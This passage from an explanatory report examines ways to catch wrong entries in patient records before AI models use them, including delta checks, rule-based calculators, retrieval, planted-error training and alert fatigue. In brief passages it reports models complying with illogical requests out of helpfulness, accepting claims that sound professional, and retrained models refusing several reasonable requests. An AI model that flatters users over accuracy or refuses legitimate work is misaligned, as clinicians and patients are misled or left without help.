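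The model should check the data before it answers. Once it has worked out a dose from the 9.4, its context contains a fluent explanation based on that value, and the models in Tsui's experiments seldom corrected errors in their own text. Checking afterwards can still catch other mistakes. In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, three models used a checklist to review their own advice on abnormal cervical screening results. The review corrected 3 of 36 responses from Gemini 3 Flash and 6 of 36 from DeepSeek V3.2, while GPT-5.3 had no unsafe major errors to correct. It made no safe answer unsafe, though the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. But this kind of checklist compares the advice with the guideline, so a dose that follows correctly from a creatinine of 9.4 would pass.

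Other results on self-checking have the same limitation. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies from January 2019 to April 2025 and report that hallucinations fell by 20% to 35% when a model reviewed its own output. They rated only 11 of the studies as high quality and did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things. A model checks for hallucinations by comparing its answer with the record, but to find wrong entries it has to compare parts of the record with one another.

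An audit can also use evidence other than measurements, such as how staff responded to a patient. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that predicts when patients in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate. The full system had an AUC of 0.816. A version that used only 29 facts about how staff had documented and managed each patient, with no measurements of the body, reached 0.767. So what staff do reveals a lot about how ill they think a patient is. If doctors had believed that the man's creatinine was 9.4, they would normally have repeated the test and called a kidney specialist. A chart with no such reaction suggests either that the value is wrong or that nobody has seen it, and the doctor needs to know in both cases.

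Most of the extra work is reading the record a second time, far enough back to include the older values. A hospital could reduce this work by checking each entry once, when it arrives, and storing the result. That would also catch some errors before anyone copied them into a summary. But software has to keep the warning attached whenever it passes the value on, or a later model will receive the value without the warning.

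### Range and delta checks outside the model

Ordinary software can compare a new value with fixed limits and with the patient's earlier results. It is the most dependable remedy for comparisons that a language model might not make, because it makes them every time, however the doctor words the question. A language model can be less thorough. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, missed ten shifted decimal points in prescriptions.

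Somebody typed the 9.4 after the laboratory had released its result, so a hospital would need to run these checks again on the data that a model is about to receive. The software could then add a line to the model's context, such as "Creatinine 9.4 mg/dL, previous value 0.9, urea and potassium normal, not confirmed". It could use the man's whole history to write that line, so this remedy also helps when the model receives only part of the record, such as the last 30 days, and that part leaves out the evidence.

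Some evidence suggests that the extra line would work. Giving Ghafouri's judges the data that the record system had returned helped them detect faults far more than changing their instructions did. But her judges were looking for faults, and nobody appears to have measured whether a model asked for a dose would pass such a warning on to the doctor. To avoid relying on the model, the software could show the warning directly on the doctor's screen.

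These checks work best on numbers in labelled fields. They can't evaluate free text such as "kidney failure, long-standing", and they would miss a fault that converted all of the man's weights in the same way. They also catch many correct results, so the software should add a warning and leave the value in place.

### Extraction by the model, decisions by rules

Another approach takes away the model's choice about whether to interrupt. The model only reads the notes and reports what they contain, and fixed rules decide whether the facts are sufficient for an answer. Vera Zúñiga tested this on missing findings, using six clinical calculators, among them HEART and Cockcroft-Gault. The system works as follows:

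1. The model labels each input to the calculator as present, absent or unknown. For everything it labels present or absent, it gives the shortest exact quotation that supports the claim, along with any value and unit and its confidence.
2. A program discards any claim whose quotation does not appear word for word in the note, and that input becomes unknown. The program also converts units and rejects implausible values.
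3. The program works out every score that is still possible. If all of them fall into the same risk category, it gives that category.
4. Otherwise it asks the clinician about an input that could change the category, and recalculates after each answer.

The study compared this with three alternatives, using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and a simulated clinician who answered correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read the notes in every method except the agent, where Claude Opus 5.5 did everything.

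| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Questions that could not change the category | Patients placed in too low a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing finding | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Treat missing findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 8.5% |

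The rules halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal saved the clinician even more time, but it led to choosing a category too early in 40% of cases.

Vera Zúñiga then made the simulated clinician less reliable, so that it left 10% of the questions unanswered and answered 5% wrongly. The rules got the category right in 87.0% of cases. Most of their errors were cases where they declined to give a category because the decisive answer was unavailable, which the study counted as an error. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell to 83.5%, and it answered too early in 2.7% of cases, which the rules never did. The method that treated missing findings as normal now had the highest accuracy of the four, 88.0%, because it rarely asked anything. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the most dangerous method, which still placed 8.4% of patients in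 too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the rules.

On untidy notes with abbreviations and typing errors, Opus 5.5 was slightly more accurate than the rules combined with Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%), so the results don't show that rules make better decisions than a leading model. The advantage of the rules is that they behave predictably and need only a model that can read the notes. Qwen3.5-9B, running on a laptop, reached 99.8% on the tidy notes. These accuracy figures are probably too high, because a Claude model wrote the notes, and in a small comparison the Claude reader scored 3.2 percentage points higher on notes written by Claude than on notes written by Qwen.

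The study did not include wrong entries, and the system as built could easily accept one. For the man in the creatinine case, the Cockcroft-Gault formula reduces to 80 divided by the creatinine. The model would report the wrong creatinine of 9.4 and quote the record exactly. Because his age, weight, sex and creatinine are all known, the program would calculate 8.5 mL/min without requesting more information. It would then place him in the lowest of the study's three categories, which are below 30 mL/min, 30 to just under 60, and 60 or above. The rule requiring exact quotations stops the model from inventing a value, but it would not catch the 9.4 because that number is in the record. The filter for implausible values might reject it if the limit were low enough, but such a limit would also reject the true results of some dialysis patients.

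A small, untested change would make the design useful for wrong data. If a delta check marked the creatinine as doubtful, the program could treat it as anything from 0.94 to 9.4. The clearance could then be anything from 8.5 to 85, which covers all three categories, so the program would prompt for a repeat test. If the only doubt were whether the creatinine was 0.9 or 1.0, the clearance would be 89 or 80. Both are in the top category, so the program would not interrupt the doctor.

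Rules also take a lot of work to write and cover only part of what doctors ask. Each calculator needs exact definitions, and where the published sources were ambiguous, Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, had to review which interpretation the program would use. A request to summarise a hospital stay has no fixed list of inputs and no categories, so the rules have nothing to compute.

### Comparison with outside sources

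If a model doesn't know that a claim is false, it needs outside information to flag it. Many systems search a collection of guidelines or drug references and add the relevant passages to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared models with and without access to clinical guidelines. Access reduced hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge. The share of answers with a citation readers could trace to a guideline rose from zero to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model.

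The fall from 42% to 4% may overstate the improvement, because the researchers calibrated the judge against human experts who could tell which answers had used the guidelines. Accuracy also improved mainly in the weaker models, and the gains in the strong ones were small or uncertain. Basu and Huynh give a more modest range for retrieval, a 30% to 50% reduction in hallucinations.

Looking things up should help with entries that contradict medical knowledge, such as a note that amoxicillin isn't a penicillin. It should also help with the invented Orrick-Velden sign, because finding nothing in a current medical index is much stronger evidence against the sign than not recognizing its name. The index can also contain terms newer than the model's training text. But it won't contain one hospital's private abbreviations, so some correct entries would fail the search too.

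Something still has to trigger the search, and a model that accepts a claim because it sounds professional is unlikely to look it up. Mount Sinai, in its press release on the *Lancet Digital Health* study, suggests that current safeguards don't reliably separate fact from fabrication in familiar clinical language. A program that looked up every drug, test and diagnosis in the record would not depend on the model to decide what to check, but it would require many more searches.

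The useful outside source for this man's creatinine is the laboratory's own computer, which still holds the value 0.94. Guidelines don't contain individual patients' results. The two copies should be identical, so a program that compared them would find the typing error with almost no false alarms. It could even catch a wrong value that looks ordinary, such as an HbA1c of 7.0% in place of 7.7%. It would not catch a sample labeled with the wrong name, because both copies would contain the other patient's result. The hospital would also have to connect its systems, and many facts, such as symptoms and home medicines, have no second copy. For those, the outside source is usually the patient, as it was for the false diabetes diagnosis in London.

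Some defences against hallucination may make wrong entries harder to flag. Basu and Huynh describe a classification in which output that contradicts the input counts as one type of hallucination. Under that definition, a model that wrote the true value, 0.94, in its summary would have hallucinated. The definition is sensible for most purposes, because a model shouldn't silently replace a result, but an automatic filter built on it could also remove a sentence such as "the true value is probably 0.94". Some of the retrieval systems in the review search the patient's own record, so they would supply the wrong entry as evidence for the answer.

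### Training on planted errors

Developers could also try training a model to flag errors. They would plant errors in patient records, ask for an ordinary task such as a dose or a summary, and reward answers that both do the task and mention the error. This would address the causes that come from post-training.

Chen and colleagues' retrained models rejected illogical requests almost every time, which is the closest existing result to getting wrong data flagged. According to Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, a press release on that study, the retrained models did not reject reasonable requests too often and still did well on ten benchmarks of general and medical knowledge. The benchmarks are weak evidence that the models accept reasonable requests, because an exam question gives a model little reason to refuse. In the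 study's more direct test, both models rejected several reasonable requests.

Training may be better at getting a model to report conflicts than at teaching it to find them. Chen and colleagues needed only 300 examples, but their models already knew the drug names and only had to act on that knowledge. Ye, Xu and colleagues had much less success teaching small models after pretraining to correct their own mistakes. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading. Basu and Huynh say specialised training reduces hallucinations by 15% to 25%, the smallest effect of any method they list, and needs a lot of computing power.

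The training examples would have to include unusual values that are correct, but even an equal mix of wrong and correct entries could mislead the model. Suppose a pattern is ten times as common in wrong entries as in correct ones. If half of the entries are wrong, the odds that an entry with that pattern is wrong are 10 to 1, or about 91%. If 1 entry in 1,000 is wrong, the odds are 10 to 999, or about 1%. A model that learned the 91% rate in training would raise far too many alarms in a hospital where errors are that rare, unless its developers corrected for the difference.

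A model trained on planted errors would also learn to flag mainly the kinds of errors its developers thought to plant. Developers can easily generate thousands of shifted decimal points, but a believable note from another patient takes more work. According to Mass General Brigham, the researchers also consider it difficult to train a model against every characteristic that could lead it to an illogical answer.

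### False alarms and ignored warnings

All of these methods have to find a few wrong entries among a very large number of correct ones. Suppose that 1 entry in 1,000 is wrong, and that a checker catches 90% of the wrong entries and flags 1% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 entries, 100 are wrong and the checker flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct entries. The share of its flags that are right is

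$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

so a doctor who follows up every flag finds about 11 correct entries for each wrong one.

Catching every wrong entry would barely raise the share of flags that are right, to about 9% (100 of 1,099). Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of its flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 correct entries, compared with 1 in 100 here.

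A second checker could help if it made different mistakes. Suppose it has the same rates as the first, its mistakes are independent, and the software shows a flag only when both checkers flag the same value. The software would then show 81 right flags and about 10 wrong ones, making 89% of them right. But the checkers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both would tend to flag values that are rare but true. If the second checker repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 14% of the flags shown would be right.

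Doctors who receive many false alarms learn to dismiss alarms in general, which is called alert fatigue. Boulanger cites research in which clinicians overrode between about half and 96% of medication safety warnings. Clinicians may have been right to override many of them, so the figures don't measure the harm from overriding, but they do show that a flag on the screen may have no effect.

A checker that finds fewer errors can therefore protect more patients. Suppose doctors, tired of false alarms, act on a random 10% of the flags from the checker above. They then correct 9 of the 100 wrong entries. A more cautious checker catches 50 of the 100 and flags 10 correct entries, so 83% of its flags are right. If doctors act on 80% of those flags, they correct 40 wrong entries. The rates are invented, but they show how comparing detection rates without measuring how doctors respond can lead a hospital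 to choose the worse checker.

Some of the burden comes from flags that don't affect the doctor's decision. The software can find these by answering the doctor's question twice, once with the entered value and once with the value that was probably meant if the entry is wrong. For the man's creatinine, the two answers differ greatly, so that flag belongs at the top of the reply, before any dose. If the doubtful entry were his height, the answers would be the same, since the formula doesn't use height, and the software could put that flag on a list for somebody to work through later.

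If 1 flag in 20 could change the current decision, showing only those would leave the doctor with about 54 flags instead of 1,089. If errors are no more common among these entries than elsewhere, still only 8% of the flags would be right. Ranking therefore doesn't make the checker more accurate, but it makes each check more worthwhile because the result could change the decision. At 8%, a check is worth doing if the harm it could prevent is more than about 12 times its burden. The harm from a wrong dose of a dangerous drug can easily be more than 12 times the burden of a repeat blood test.

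Vera Zúñiga's study provides some evidence for asking selectively. In one version, the program also asked the clinician to confirm values that mattered to the decision when the model's confidence in its reading was below 90%. Over the 1,200 cases, this led to about 18 requests, which caught 9 misreadings. Raising the threshold to 99% caught 19 misreadings but led to about 989 requests, and accuracy rose only from 99.7% to 99.8%. In these cases the model had misread a correct note, but checking for wrong entries involves the same choice of threshold.

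Boulanger also cites evidence that clinicians heed warnings more often when software sorts them by severity and interrupts only for the most serious. When a doctor asks for a summary, which may inform many later decisions, sorting warnings by severity is easier than sorting them by their effect on a particular decision. A false diagnosis of kidney failure might change nothing today but rule out a scan next month, so someone, such as a pharmacist or a records clerk, needs to be responsible for the less urgent flags. Basu and Huynh found that human review reduced hallucinations by 85% to 95%, the most of any method they reviewed. But it takes continuing expert time, which a checker with too many false alarms would use up.
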